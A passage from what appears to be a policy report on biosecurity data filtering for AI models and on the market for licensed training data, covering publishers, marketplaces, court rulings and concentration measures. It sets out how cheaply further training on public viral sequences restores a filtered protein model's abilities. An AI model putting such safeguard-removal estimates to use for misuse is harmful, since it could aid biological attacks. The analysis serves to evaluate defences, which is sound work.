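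The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and corpus, so small differences between sizes may be due to the random starting point. They also used only one architecture, and other protein models predict viral proteins better than ESM-2 does. The training runs were less than a third as long as those of the original ESM-2, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when they stopped, so full-length training would probably have shown a larger effect.

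### One virus family accounts for most of the loss

Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's added loss, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. On mutations, the average rank correlation fell by 0.342 across the six retrovirus datasets. Those six make up about half of the total decline over all 31:

(6 × 0.342) / (31 × 0.124) ≈ 0.53.

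It is also the only family for which the researchers can be confident that filtering hurt mutation predictions. For the family that includes influenza, the fall was just 0.018 across nine datasets.

The likely reason is that filtering can only take away what a model would otherwise have learned. The unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model had a loss of 1.05 nats on retroviral proteins, a typical probability of 35% for the correct letter. For the next-best family the loss was 1.64 nats, or 19%. Across families, filtering tended to do more damage where the unfiltered model had performed better. Performance also fell less on mutation tests of a protein's stability than on tests of its function, perhaps because a model can learn more about stability from non-viral proteins.

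Maiwald and colleagues report that the effect is concentrated in viruses that infect humans, but retroviruses dominate that group. Viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens, excluding influenza A, made up nearly 10% of the test sequences but accounted for only about 5% of the added loss at 650 million parameters. A filter could therefore perform well on average and still do very little about a particular dangerous virus.

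The tests all measure predictions about viral proteins rather than harm. No benchmark yet shows how a change in those scores affects what someone could do with the model.

### What it costs to undo the filter

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the viral proteins they had removed, and recorded when each caught up with an unfiltered model of the same size. Restoring the largest model's performance on the gap-filling task took the most computing, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations). The range is wide because they checked that model at only four points.

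An H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform up to 989 × 10^12 operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of that, and Maiwald and colleagues assume 34%. The upper figure then works out as follows:

- 0.34 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 3.36 × 10^14 operations a second
- 24 × 10^18 ÷ (3.36 × 10^14) ≈ 71,400 seconds, or 19.8 hours
- 19.8 hours × $4 an hour ≈ $79.

Restoring the average score on viral mutations took at most 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about $23. The restored model was slightly worse on non-viral proteins. After the same additional training on laboratory measurements, the restored and unfiltered models performed almost equally well.

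A filtered 3-billion-parameter model regained some of the ability without any viral data. Training it on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised its rank correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one was still 0.091 behind. Based on these figures, the unfiltered model started at only about 0.26, which is a weak correlation.

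Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, since it rose with size. On the slowest-recovering group of viruses, the 650-million-parameter model needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, or about $15, while the 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs. However, the larger model uses 4.1 times as much computing for each token, so it needed between 0.7 and 1.4 times as many tokens as the smaller one. The rise between these two models may therefore only reflect the extra computing per token. If the number of tokens stayed the same, a model ten times larger than the 3-billion-parameter one would cost about ten times as much to restore, or up to $800, which would deter few people able to use such a model.

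The computing cost is no higher for text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the retraining runs in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would cost about $50 if a suitable dataset already exists. O'Brien's team had expected getting that dataset to be the hard part.

### Can anyone identify the dangerous data?

The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) raised a more basic objection to filtering biological data. Researchers can rarely tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. They therefore can't know in advance which data points to remove so that a model can't predict what makes a virus more virulent but can still predict that a virus used to carry a vaccine will not cause disease. The main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which the Academies consider impractical and expect to hinder research, because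 the best models rely on all the data they can get.

Maiwald and colleagues' results answer part of the objection. Developers can filter out whole virus families by their labels without knowing which features matter. Excluding every viral protein removed less than 1% of the corpus and had little effect on performance in tests of non-viral proteins. When the researchers excluded only some families, the losses in performance were largely confined to those families. Most of the apparent exceptions were families with few test sequences, for which the estimates are unreliable.

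A narrow filter also achieved much of what a wide one did. At 650 million parameters, removing only the families that infect humans raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences and raised the loss by 0.161 nats. But the extra benefit of wide filtering grew with model size, and nobody has tested the narrow filters at 3 billion parameters.

The Academies' own example is harder to answer because the dangerous prediction and the useful one both depend on knowledge of viruses, so removing a viral family's data weakens both. A vaccine designer needs good predictions about viral mutations as much as an attacker does. The objection therefore looks too strong for biology as a whole but still holds within virology, where a filtered model would be less useful to people working against disease.

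### When the removed data is public

The $79 covers computing but not the cost of finding and preparing the viral sequences. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable because most of the relevant protein data is public. All the data they used came from public sources.

Without that data, undoing the filter would be much harder. The models became good at predicting a virus family mainly by training on that family, and training on other families helped little. Someone with a filtered model but no data on the missing family would probably get poor predictions, though further training on permitted data might restore some accuracy. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, and that controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them may also be necessary. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*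 likewise says that excluding data slows or deters misuse but does not block it.

Filtering therefore protects only as long as the removed data is hard to get. It is too late to restrict sequences already in public databases, since anyone may have a copy. Proposals such as Biosecurity Data Levels, a scheme of graded controls on pathogen data, could still restrict newly generated data. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, prefers tiered access to the riskiest datasets over filtering, which he considers much less effective once a model's weights are open. He also warns that biological data is already scarce compared with the text available to language models, and that overly strict controls would hold back useful tools.

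The All of Us Research Program, run by the US National Institutes of Health, is a working example of tight control over human genetic data. Approved researchers can analyse the data inside the programme's own computing environment, but they may not take individual records out or use the data to train outside models. A safeguard against retraining would require that last restriction, though the National Academies regard it as a reason why the programme may be a poor guide for other biological data.

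Restricting data can also make models harder to assess. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders can't easily judge what a model trained on proprietary or state-controlled data might do. Restrictions on training might also be too narrow, because some protein models look up related sequences while they run. Maiwald and colleagues suspect that filtering would affect these models less, since a user could supply the missing viral proteins when running the model.

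A seller of training data achieves almost nothing by withholding a viral sequence that anyone can download for free. Withholding could make a difference only for material that is not public, such as a company's unpublished laboratory measurements.

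## Who sells training data and how concentrated the market is

The second premise is that the sellers of training data are few enough to supervise, either through a regulator that inspects contracts or an industry code with penalties. The sellers are fairly easy to identify, but each one's share of the market is much harder to determine because most of the contracts are private.

### Publishers, societies and platforms

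Large news and magazine groups mostly negotiate their own contracts. Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, keeps a list of these contracts that had 41 entries in May 2026. The contracts commonly let a chatbot use the publisher's articles to answer questions and let the publisher build products with the AI developer's technology.

One of the latest deals shows how little the parties disclose. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that the magazine group's departing chief executive told an internal meeting of about 5,000 people about a multi-year agreement with Meta, and two people passed the news on. Meta's other partners have said almost nothing about how their deals work, though an executive at the magazine publisher People Inc. described its agreement as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Under terms like these, the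 developer presumably takes what it wants, and the price gives neither side a reason to track which articles it took.

The deals are rarely exclusive, so an archive licensed to one developer is usually still available to others. Condé Nast, for example, has licensed its work to OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, and is suing a fourth developer, Cohere, for copying it without permission.

Academic publishers sell in a similar way, and they matter more here because they hold more technical biology. Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026) cites a March 2026 report in which the Publishers Association, the British trade body, expected every major UK academic publisher to be in the market by the end of the year.

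Smaller publishers have fewer choices, since most news publishers can afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A collecting society can help them by licensing many owners' works together and dividing the money. The Internet Licensing Collective, formerly called RSL, works this way. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) describes its first sale. Yahoo pays a blanket fee for access to everything in the collective, which it uses in its AI search engine, Scout. The fee rises with Yahoo's revenue, and each publisher's share depends on how Scout uses its work. The collective's co-founder would not say how much Yahoo pays.

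According to an earlier account in Columbia Journalism Review, IAC, the parent company of People Inc., tried to form a coalition of publishers to bargain jointly, but it collapsed because their business interests conflicted.

Online platforms sell what their users write. Reddit, a discussion site, licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI, and says any commercial use of its data needs a licence. It has sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic's software accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Reddit asked the company to stop. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects press coverage of the OpenAI agreement, including a September 2026 report that both of Reddit's licences expire in 2027.

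### Marketplaces and brokers

A marketplace could make supervision easier, since one operator would see many publishers' sales. Three large technology companies have announced or started projects like this, but none is yet a general market for training data.

Microsoft introduced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Publishers set their own terms, developers choose content from the catalogue, and payment depends on use. Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) calls the marketplace a pilot, designed with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, People Inc. and others, and names Yahoo as an early buyer. The marketplace offers content for "grounding", another name for retrieval. Publishers Weekly's *Microsoft, Amazon Plan AI Content Marketplaces* adds that the first use would be in Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

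Amazon's marketplace is less certain. *Amazon plans to launch AI content marketplace, The Information reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report that the company's cloud division had circulated slides mentioning one. Google has its own pilot, which *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models* (Southern, 2026) compares with its rivals' schemes.

Cloudflare handles the traffic of more than 20% of the world's websites. Its Pay Per Crawl system lets each site owner admit an AI company's crawler, block it, or charge it. If the owner charges, Cloudflare answers the crawler's request with a web code meaning "payment required". To get the page, the crawler must repeat the request and agree to pay. Cloudflare then bills the AI company and passes the money on to the site owner. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) also announced a feature that gives approved crawlers a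 list of the sites that charge.

The scheme has grown slowly. It opened to selected customers in July 2025 and was still in closed beta in November 2026, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026), which summarises an industry guide. Cloudflare had not named any AI company that was paying. An AI company that keeps a copy of a page pays for it only once, however often it uses the copy. In July 2026 Cloudflare began moving towards payment for use instead. PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations* describes two trials, neither with a published price. In one, the search company Ceramic.ai pays when a publisher's content appears in its results. In the other, You.com lets AI agents buy single items when they need them.

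Specialist brokers deal in material that is harder to crawl. Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures, has licensed content to OpenAI and to the video company Synthesia. Newer firms such as Protege arrange licences for data that was mostly never on the web, including medical records and film footage. If withholding data can work only when the data isn't public, these firms matter more to the proposal than newspapers do, though they get much less press coverage.

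Other suppliers, such as Scale AI and Mercor, commission new data by recruiting people to write, label or check examples for developers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta have all used Scale AI, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it for $14.3 billion. If a seller refuses to license an account of some technique, a developer could pay a specialist to write one.

Finally, some firms collect web pages at scale and resell the contents. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) names Exa, Parallel and Tavily, whose customers include AI companies, advertising agencies, investment firms and publishers. One estimate puts this business at about $1 billion, very little of which reaches the newsrooms that produced the work. Even if a publisher refuses to sell to a developer, resellers may collect and sell its work without asking.

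The few known prices vary enormously.

| Deal | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp with OpenAI | Over $250 million across five years | Press Gazette |
| News Corp with Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Davies |
| The New York Times with Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Columbia Journalism Review |
| Reddit with OpenAI | About $70 million | Cen and colleagues |
| OpenAI's offers to news organisations in 2024 | $1–5 million a year | Press Gazette |
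| Any website using Pay Per Crawl | At least $0.001 a page | Rijo |

At Cloudflare's minimum price, a site would need 50 billion paid fetches a year to match what News Corp can earn from Meta.

### From training to answering

Early licences mostly covered training, but developers have increasingly paid to retrieve content while a model is answering a question. Rob Kelly, who hosts a programme about the media business, has logged 99 AI licensing deals. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, Kelly counted training as the emphasis in roughly 40–50%.

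The two figures measure slightly different things. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Still, licensing is fairly clearly shifting from training towards supplying content for search and AI answers. Microsoft's marketplace sells content for grounding, the Internet Licensing Collective's first licence is for a search engine, and Cloudflare's new trials pay when content appears in an answer. Some deals were meant for this kind of use from the start. In October 2024, according to Digiday, Meta agreed to pay Reuters so that Meta's chatbot could answer questions about the news in real time.

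The shift makes commercial sense because a model learns nothing from pretraining about later events, so a chatbot has to look up this morning's news to answer questions about it. Davies connects Meta's recent deals to the spread of its assistant, Muse, into new countries, where people ask about local news, sport and politics. Pachal adds that developers hesitate to pay for training when a court might let them do it for free a few months later, but their legal position looks weaker when a chatbot's answer replaces the original article.

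Kelly thinks training deals will continue. He expects people to keep recording more of the world, from phone video to cameras in sports arenas, and thinks it is wrong to say that models have run out of material. These new recordings would probably reach developers through brokers and commissioned projects rather than publishers.

For the safety proposal, the shift means that the best-organised part of the market increasingly supplies documents for models to consult when answering rather than to train on. A marketplace could still refuse to supply a dangerous paper, and this would have some value, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well once they had the relevant abstract. But refusing would not change the training corpus, and the marketplace's records would contain little information about what went into it.

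### Why developers pay at all

Developers can still copy much of the web without paying, but site owners have made copying harder, which is one reason to buy data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) documented the start of this change by auditing the robots.txt files of about 14,000 websites. Site owners use these files to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. In a single year, owners had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used training corpus drawn from the web, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

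A robots.txt file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. Owners have since turned to tools that enforce their wishes, and some no longer need to act themselves. *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare changed its default treatment of AI crawlers for some websites in July 2026.

Crawling has continued anyway. Cloudflare found that training accounted for nearly 80% of AI crawler activity in September 2025, up from 72% a year earlier. Pachal cites DataDome's finding that scraping rose by 185% in a year. Both companies sell protection against crawlers, so they have an interest in such figures, but few others can measure the traffic. Developers seem to be paying for answers while still collecting most of their training text by crawling.

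The other reason to buy is the risk of losing in court. By May 2026, publishers had brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI and about six against the search company Perplexity. A group of nine American regional newspapers is asking for more than $10 billion.

### What the courts have decided

In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors, but they have decided the AI cases mainly on whether the copying serves a new purpose (transformative use) and whether it harms the market for the original.

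In June 2025 a federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books and scan them. He left for trial the claim over Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. He then allowed three authors to represent writers across the country whose books the company had pirated. Anthropic objected that the damages could run to billions, and that the court had not properly considered books with no identifiable owner, split rights or a defunct publisher (UTS, 2025). In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books.

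Anthropic paid the settlement because of how it had obtained the books, after winning on whether it could train on them. The settlement is therefore not a price for training data, though it is sometimes taken as one. If anything, the case showed developers that they could train on books lawfully and cheaply by buying one copy of each.

In the same week as the *Bartz* ruling, another federal judge ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but largely because the authors who sued had presented weak evidence of harm. He thought unlicensed training would often be unlawful, because a model's output could flood the market for the works it was trained on. The two judges disagreed about this argument, which is the one most likely to decide later cases.

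The most closely watched of these is the New York Times' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in December 2023 and was still far from over in October 2026. The US Department of Justice has filed a statement in the case arguing that training is fair use, though it also conceded that an output that reconstructs a copyrighted work may not be transformative. Pachal reports that documents unsealed in the case could help the newspaper show market harm, because OpenAI's head of ChatGPT had written that its products "are largely substitutive, period".

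In the European Union, a 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. Disputes there are about what counts as opting out and whether the exception covers training at all. DPCMO, which represents Danish publishers, is suing OpenAI, arguing that its members could not opt out before Denmark adopted the exception in the summer of 2023. In Germany, a music rights society won a case against OpenAI that Press Gazette lists among the first to clarify the law. A report in Cen and colleagues' dataset says a Munich court held OpenAI directly liable both for training its models and for their output.

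The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, and the government has not decided whether to widen it. Lewis Silkin suggests that this uncertainty may be holding back licensing. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court decided in November 2025 that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training, which took place abroad.

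### How a ruling would change the market

If American courts firmly settled that training is fair use, developers would not need to license text they can lawfully read. The market in training rights would shrink to material they cannot otherwise get, such as paywalled archives, unpublished records and commissioned work. News publishers could still charge for the use of current articles in AI answers. The training market would be smaller, but it would consist largely of the non-public material for which withholding makes a difference to what models learn.

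A firm ruling the other way would bring far more of the corpus under licence, which would raise *c*, the coverage term in the earlier calculation. It would also create a huge number of potential sellers. Anthropic's objections in the authors' case give an idea of how hard it would be to find the owner of each work and establish who holds which rights. Developers would probably turn to collecting societies and brokers that could clear many works at once, or do without works whose owners they couldn't find. Supervision might become easier if a few large intermediaries handled most sales. However, a blanket licence lets the buyer use everything in the collection, so a society would have to add a screening step that its business does not otherwise need.

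Under either ruling, developers could still train on text that its owners give away, and much scientific writing is licensed for reuse.

### Measuring concentration

A market is concentrated when a few firms account for most of it. Economists often measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

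Here *s*₁ is the first firm's share as a fraction, and *n* is the number of firms. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. A monopoly scores 1 and a market of *n* equal firms scores 1/*n*, so dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18, which they write as 1,800 on a scale of 10,000.

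The index differs for sellers, buyers and intermediaries in the same market. In a hypothetical market, for example, four developers spend a total of $100 million a year on training data. They buy it from 200 publishers that each sell $0.5 million worth, and 60% of the sales go through two marketplaces.

| Side of the invented market | Shares | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
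| Sellers | 200 publishers with 0.5% each | 0.005 | 200 |
| Buyers | 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Marketplaces | 75% and 25% of marketplace sales | 0.625 | 1.6 |

A regulator that supervised both marketplaces would have only two firms to watch, but it would miss 40% of sales despite the very high index. In the earlier calculation, *s*, the share of licensed sales that supervised sellers handle, would be 0.6. Developers could also move more purchases to direct deals if the marketplaces became strict. The index is therefore not enough to judge the second premise without information about how easily buyers can go elsewhere.

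### What the available records show

No public source gives each seller's share of the training data market or each developer's share of the spending. Contracts are confidential, and even companies that publish accounts combine AI licensing with other income. For example, People Inc. reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026, with significant contributions from both Meta and Apple News. The Publishers Association says the market is worth "many multiples of public estimates", but as a trade body it has an interest in showing that licensing works while the government considers a copyright exception.

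Counting deals gives a rough substitute. OpenAI is the buyer in 17 of the 41 entries on Press Gazette's list. Perplexity has five, Microsoft and the search company ProRata four each, Meta and Amazon three each, Google two, and three other companies one each. Treating these counts as market shares gives an HHI among buyers of

(17² + 5² + 4² + 4² + 3² + 3² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 41² = 371 / 1,681 ≈ 0.22,

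equivalent to about 4.5 equal buyers. No publisher's name, by contrast, appears in more than four entries, and one ProRata entry alone covers more than 500 publications.

This measure is crude because it counts a $1 million contract the same as a $50 million one. It also leaves out scientific publishers almost entirely, along with commissioned data and undisclosed deals. Many of the deals it does count are for using content in AI answers rather than for training. The list seems to run from newest to oldest, and none of the first 12 entries involves OpenAI, so buying may be becoming less concentrated.

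David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, described the same imbalance to the Reuters Institute, saying that sellers are fragmented while buyers are "a handful of players with endless resources". OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, and Google signs a few more.

Cen and colleagues compiled a much larger dataset. Their software searched Google month by month, starting in November 2022, for news of deals and partnerships involving 36 AI developers. A language model then read more than 13,000 documents and recorded who supplied, funded or worked with whom. The researchers checked 50 of the records by hand. They fully confirmed 45, found an error in one, and could not check the other four because of problems such as deleted pages.

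| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 559 | 71% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 85% | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 0.054 | 18.4 |

Data is the least concentrated of the three, which fits Hausenloy and colleagues' view that chips are easier to control. It is still far from evenly spread. If all 559 companies had equal shares, the index would be 1/559 (0.0018), about a fourteenth of the actual figure.

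However, the "share" in this index is a company's share of publicly reported relationships, counted by month, not its share of the training data market. A small partnership that the press mentions often can therefore outweigh a large purchase that it mentions once. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. The data category also mixes buyers with sellers. Google and OpenAI rank first and second in it for connecting the most separate groups. Because the search began with large developers, small brokers that sell to each other are probably missing.

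A supervisor would face a similar gap. In their review of earlier research, Cen and colleagues mention interviews in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. A publisher that sells its archive to a broker probably knows the broker but may not know the developer, and the developer may not know every owner whose work the broker supplies. A supervisor who inspected one contract would then see only one of the sales between owner and developer.

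The evidence is therefore against the second premise as it stands. Many sellers of several different kinds offer training data, and one seller's data can often replace another's. Pachal quotes a commentator's view that most content isn't distinctive enough to command a price, since an AI system needs only one good enchilada recipe. The same would be true of a standard laboratory technique that dozens of textbooks describe. A few sellers may have something unique, such as a company's unpublished measurements, and a regulator could perhaps supervise those sellers individually once it had identified them.

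Large developers are much easier to count than sellers. Requiring them to report or screen the data they buy would therefore cover more of the trade with fewer inspections than a rule on sellers, and it would apply whether they bought directly, through a marketplace or from a reseller. It would still miss small teams fine-tuning open-weight models. Such teams need little data and may never appear in a deal tracker.

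## Whether dangerous material passes through licensed sale

A rule on sales, whether it binds the seller or the buyer, can only affect material that is sold. The third premise is therefore that enough of the hazardous biology in a training corpus arrives under licence. This share is the coverage, *c* in the earlier calculation. Developers don't publish it, and they reveal too little about their corpora for others to calculate it. One can still roughly estimate how large it could be from where dangerous biology is found and what publishers have sold.

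### Where dangerous biology sits

A developer can read about half of all research articles without paying. *How much content can AI legally exploit?*, by Delta Think, a consultancy that follows scholarly publishing, puts the open-access share of journal output at half, using data for 2023. If dangerous papers are about as open as other papers, a publisher's refusal to sell could limit access to at most half of them.

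Most open-access licences still require credit to the author, and a language model doesn't credit the work it was trained on. Delta Think therefore sees closed articles as easier to license, since the publisher can grant permission. That may raise coverage slightly, but only among developers who worry about the terms.

Subscription articles often become free to read. University of California's *American Society for Microbiology* lists the *Journal of Virology* as one of the society's six subscription research journals. According to California Digital Library's *American Society for Microbiology journals* (2025), the society makes a year's issues free immediately if it meets its funding targets, and otherwise makes each article free after one year. Developers tend to buy material more than a year old. The New Publishing Standard, a trade blog, reports that the training licences sold by the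 academic publisher Wiley typically cover work at least three years old. On the society's schedule, an article of that age would already have been free for at least two years.

Preprints, the drafts scientists post before journal review, are free from the day they appear. The viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues used to undo their own filters are also free. Ordinary web pages carry news stories, lecture notes and exam questions that repeat the papers' findings. Crawlers can't reach unpublished laboratory results, but most of their holders have never offered them for sale either.

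### What the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed

An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* is a rare record of where dangerous material appears in a real training corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained only on public datasets, so none of their data passed through licensed sale, and the unfiltered model still picked up proxy knowledge.

The late-stage mix was the last 50 billion tokens of training. Most of the documents that the filters removed from it came from peS2o, a collection of scientific papers from the search engine Semantic Scholar, and most of the rest were web pages.

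| Source | Share of late-stage tokens | What a small sample of the removed documents contained |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 50.0% | Scientific papers, but also general news about COVID-19 |
| peS2o | 22.9% | Biomedical, public health and virology papers |
| Instruction examples | 16.9% | A summary of an article on Ebola, and a translation exercise that mentions drought |
| Wikipedia | 7.4% | Drugs and antimicrobial resistance, but also non-technical pages that mention a pandemic |
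| StackExchange, a set of question-and-answer sites | 2.8% | Mostly false positives |

The peS2o collection has 31.1 million entries and 11.45 billion tokens, an average of about 370 tokens per entry. That is roughly the length of an abstract, so most entries are probably abstracts, not full papers. Publishers generally let anyone read an abstract, even when they charge for the article. A publisher that withheld the full text of a virology journal would therefore leave much of this knowledge freely available.

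The breakdown probably overstates the importance of papers. The researchers deliberately put extra science into the late-stage mix, and they trained their classifier largely on papers, so it may recognise papers best. The main corpus consisted entirely of web pages and was much larger. The number of documents the strong filter removed at each stage was

- main corpus: 0.0842 × 409.9 million ≈ 34.5 million
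- late stage: 0.0936 × 89.1 million ≈ 8.3 million.

By this count, at least four in five of the removed documents were web pages, though some of those pages were copies of scientific papers.

Neither figure is a count of dangerous documents. The researchers print a handful of the removed documents, including a report on oil prices that mentions the Omicron variant, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to hide source code. The classifier reviewed all three and still marked them for removal.

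This was partly by design. The researchers set the classifier to delete any document that scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. It processed long documents in pieces, and one flagged piece was enough to remove the whole document. The keyword list used before the classifier has 6,178 terms, including ones as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells".

In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of proxy documents. Its precision was 58% on a test set built from labelled papers and 44% on one that also included web pages. Proxy material made up more than a third of the second set but must be far rarer on the web, so precision there is probably much lower. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on web data because labelling enough real documents would have been too much work.

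### Dual-use research among preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for dual-use research on bioRxiv, a large server for biology preprints. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025, then used software to select the 2,361 (4.5%) that contained a term from a list of pathogens, toxins, techniques and policy phrases. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work changes which species a pathogen can infect, or gives details of how to produce it. The model repeated the assessment three times, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

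The model flagged 232 of the 1,000. If those papers are typical of everything that passed the keyword search, the rate for the whole server is

(0.232 × 2,361) / 52,713 ≈ 1%.

The scoring is too unreliable to put much weight on that figure. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80, and GPT-4.1 did not reach it on any criterion. Agreement was lowest on routes to making or acquiring an agent (0.33) and details relevant to weapons (0.40), probably the criteria that matter most. A second model gave the same papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Nobody has yet compared the scores with human judgements on a large scale.

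Preprints that contained none of the listed terms averaged 0.02, so the models can separate relevant subjects from irrelevant ones, but they can't yet grade how dangerous a paper is within a relevant subject. The true rate on bioRxiv might be well above or below 1%, depending on how dangerous a paper must be to count.

All of these abstracts and their preprints are free to read. A journal that later publishes one of these papers behind a paywall is selling work that is also available for free. The example given of a flagged paper, a study of a bat coronavirus, later appeared in *PLoS Pathogens*, an open-access journal.

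The study by Sharma and colleagues may understate the case for the proposal, because it did not look at methods sections, supplementary files or code, which usually hold the quantities and steps that someone in a laboratory would need. An abstract is nearly always free, while the methods of a subscription article are not, so licensed sale may cover a larger share of this practical detail than of the facts that multiple-choice questions test.

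### What academic publishers have sold

Academic publishers have sold a lot of material to AI developers, but much of it has been books. Taylor & Francis, a large academic publisher owned by Informa, agreed in 2024 to give Microsoft access to part of its library for training language models. Bloomberg Law's *Academic Publishers Sign AI Deals as US Cuts Research Grants* (2025) puts the price at $10 million and Informa's total data access sales that year at $75 million.

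Wiley earned $23 million from AI licences in its 2024 financial year and $40 million in 2025, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Reports Big Jump in Profits in Fiscal 2025*. MarketBeat's *John Wiley & Sons Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* attributes $29 million of the 2025 total to the Learning division, which sells textbooks and professional books. Research journals therefore brought in at most about a quarter of the 2025 total.

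Josh Jarrett, who runs Wiley's AI licensing, told The Scholarly Kitchen (2024) that companies training general models wanted books and web text that teach language, reasoning and general knowledge, and were less interested in niche journal articles. Companies adapting a model to one field, such as pharmaceuticals, wanted specialised material, he said, and demand for journals was emerging. If he is right, the technical papers of most concern are more likely to reach a fine-tuned specialist model than a general chatbot's pretraining corpus. The buyers would then be smaller and harder to track than the leading developers.

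Sage, Oxford University Press and De Gruyter Brill also have existing or planned deals, according to Boston College Law Library's *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI*. In a report quoted by Digital Scholarship's *Publishers are Selling Papers to Train AIs*, Roger Schonfeld of the research organisation Ithaka S+R says that its list of such deals covers only public ones and that several others are probably undisclosed. Informa has declined to name one of its buyers.

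None of the terms these publishers have publicly described excludes or flags hazardous papers. The Bookseller's *Taylor & Francis set to make £58m from AI in 2024* reports that the Microsoft agreement is non-exclusive, limits how much text the system may reproduce word for word, and preserves authors' royalties. De Gruyter Brill's *Information for authors on artificial intelligence* lists the publisher's conditions, which include permission from rights holders, fair payment, and removal of the content when the contract ends. Removal can delete the files but not what a model has already learned from them.

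Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* notes that no standard terms have emerged for matters such as price, whether authors can opt out, whether a model's output can cite its source, and how to handle a retraction when a model has already trained on the paper. A publisher that recognised a paper's danger only after selling it would face the same problem as with a retraction.

Confidential contracts could still contain safety clauses, so the lack of any public mention of them is weak evidence that they don't exist. But *What Publishing Leaders Say About AI When They're Not on Panels* (Cochran and Toler, 2026) describes a physics publisher that had no policy or precedent for handling a request from a company that would not give its name or say what it wanted the content for. It refused the request.

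Any voluntary policy would also depend on who owns the catalogue. Informa announced in October 2026 that it would separate Taylor & Francis from the rest of its business, and Clarke & Esposito's *Separation* (2026) discusses both a sale and a stock market listing. A new owner that had paid billions of dollars might have a different view of AI income.

News licensing is much broader but much less relevant. By February 2025, Brown had counted 100 confirmed AI deals in *Platforms and Publishers*, with 704 news brands thought to be part of them. News archives have many articles about outbreaks and few about laboratory technique. They are mostly the kind of text that O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed by mistake, so a rule that applied to every newspaper licence would hardly change how much dangerous material is covered.

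### Calculating the effect

The earlier formula combined coverage, supervision and recall (*r*) but left out open copies. To include them, let *u* be the share of caught items that have no other copy within the developer's reach. If every seller takes part, the hazardous material in the corpus falls by

*c* × *r* × *u*.

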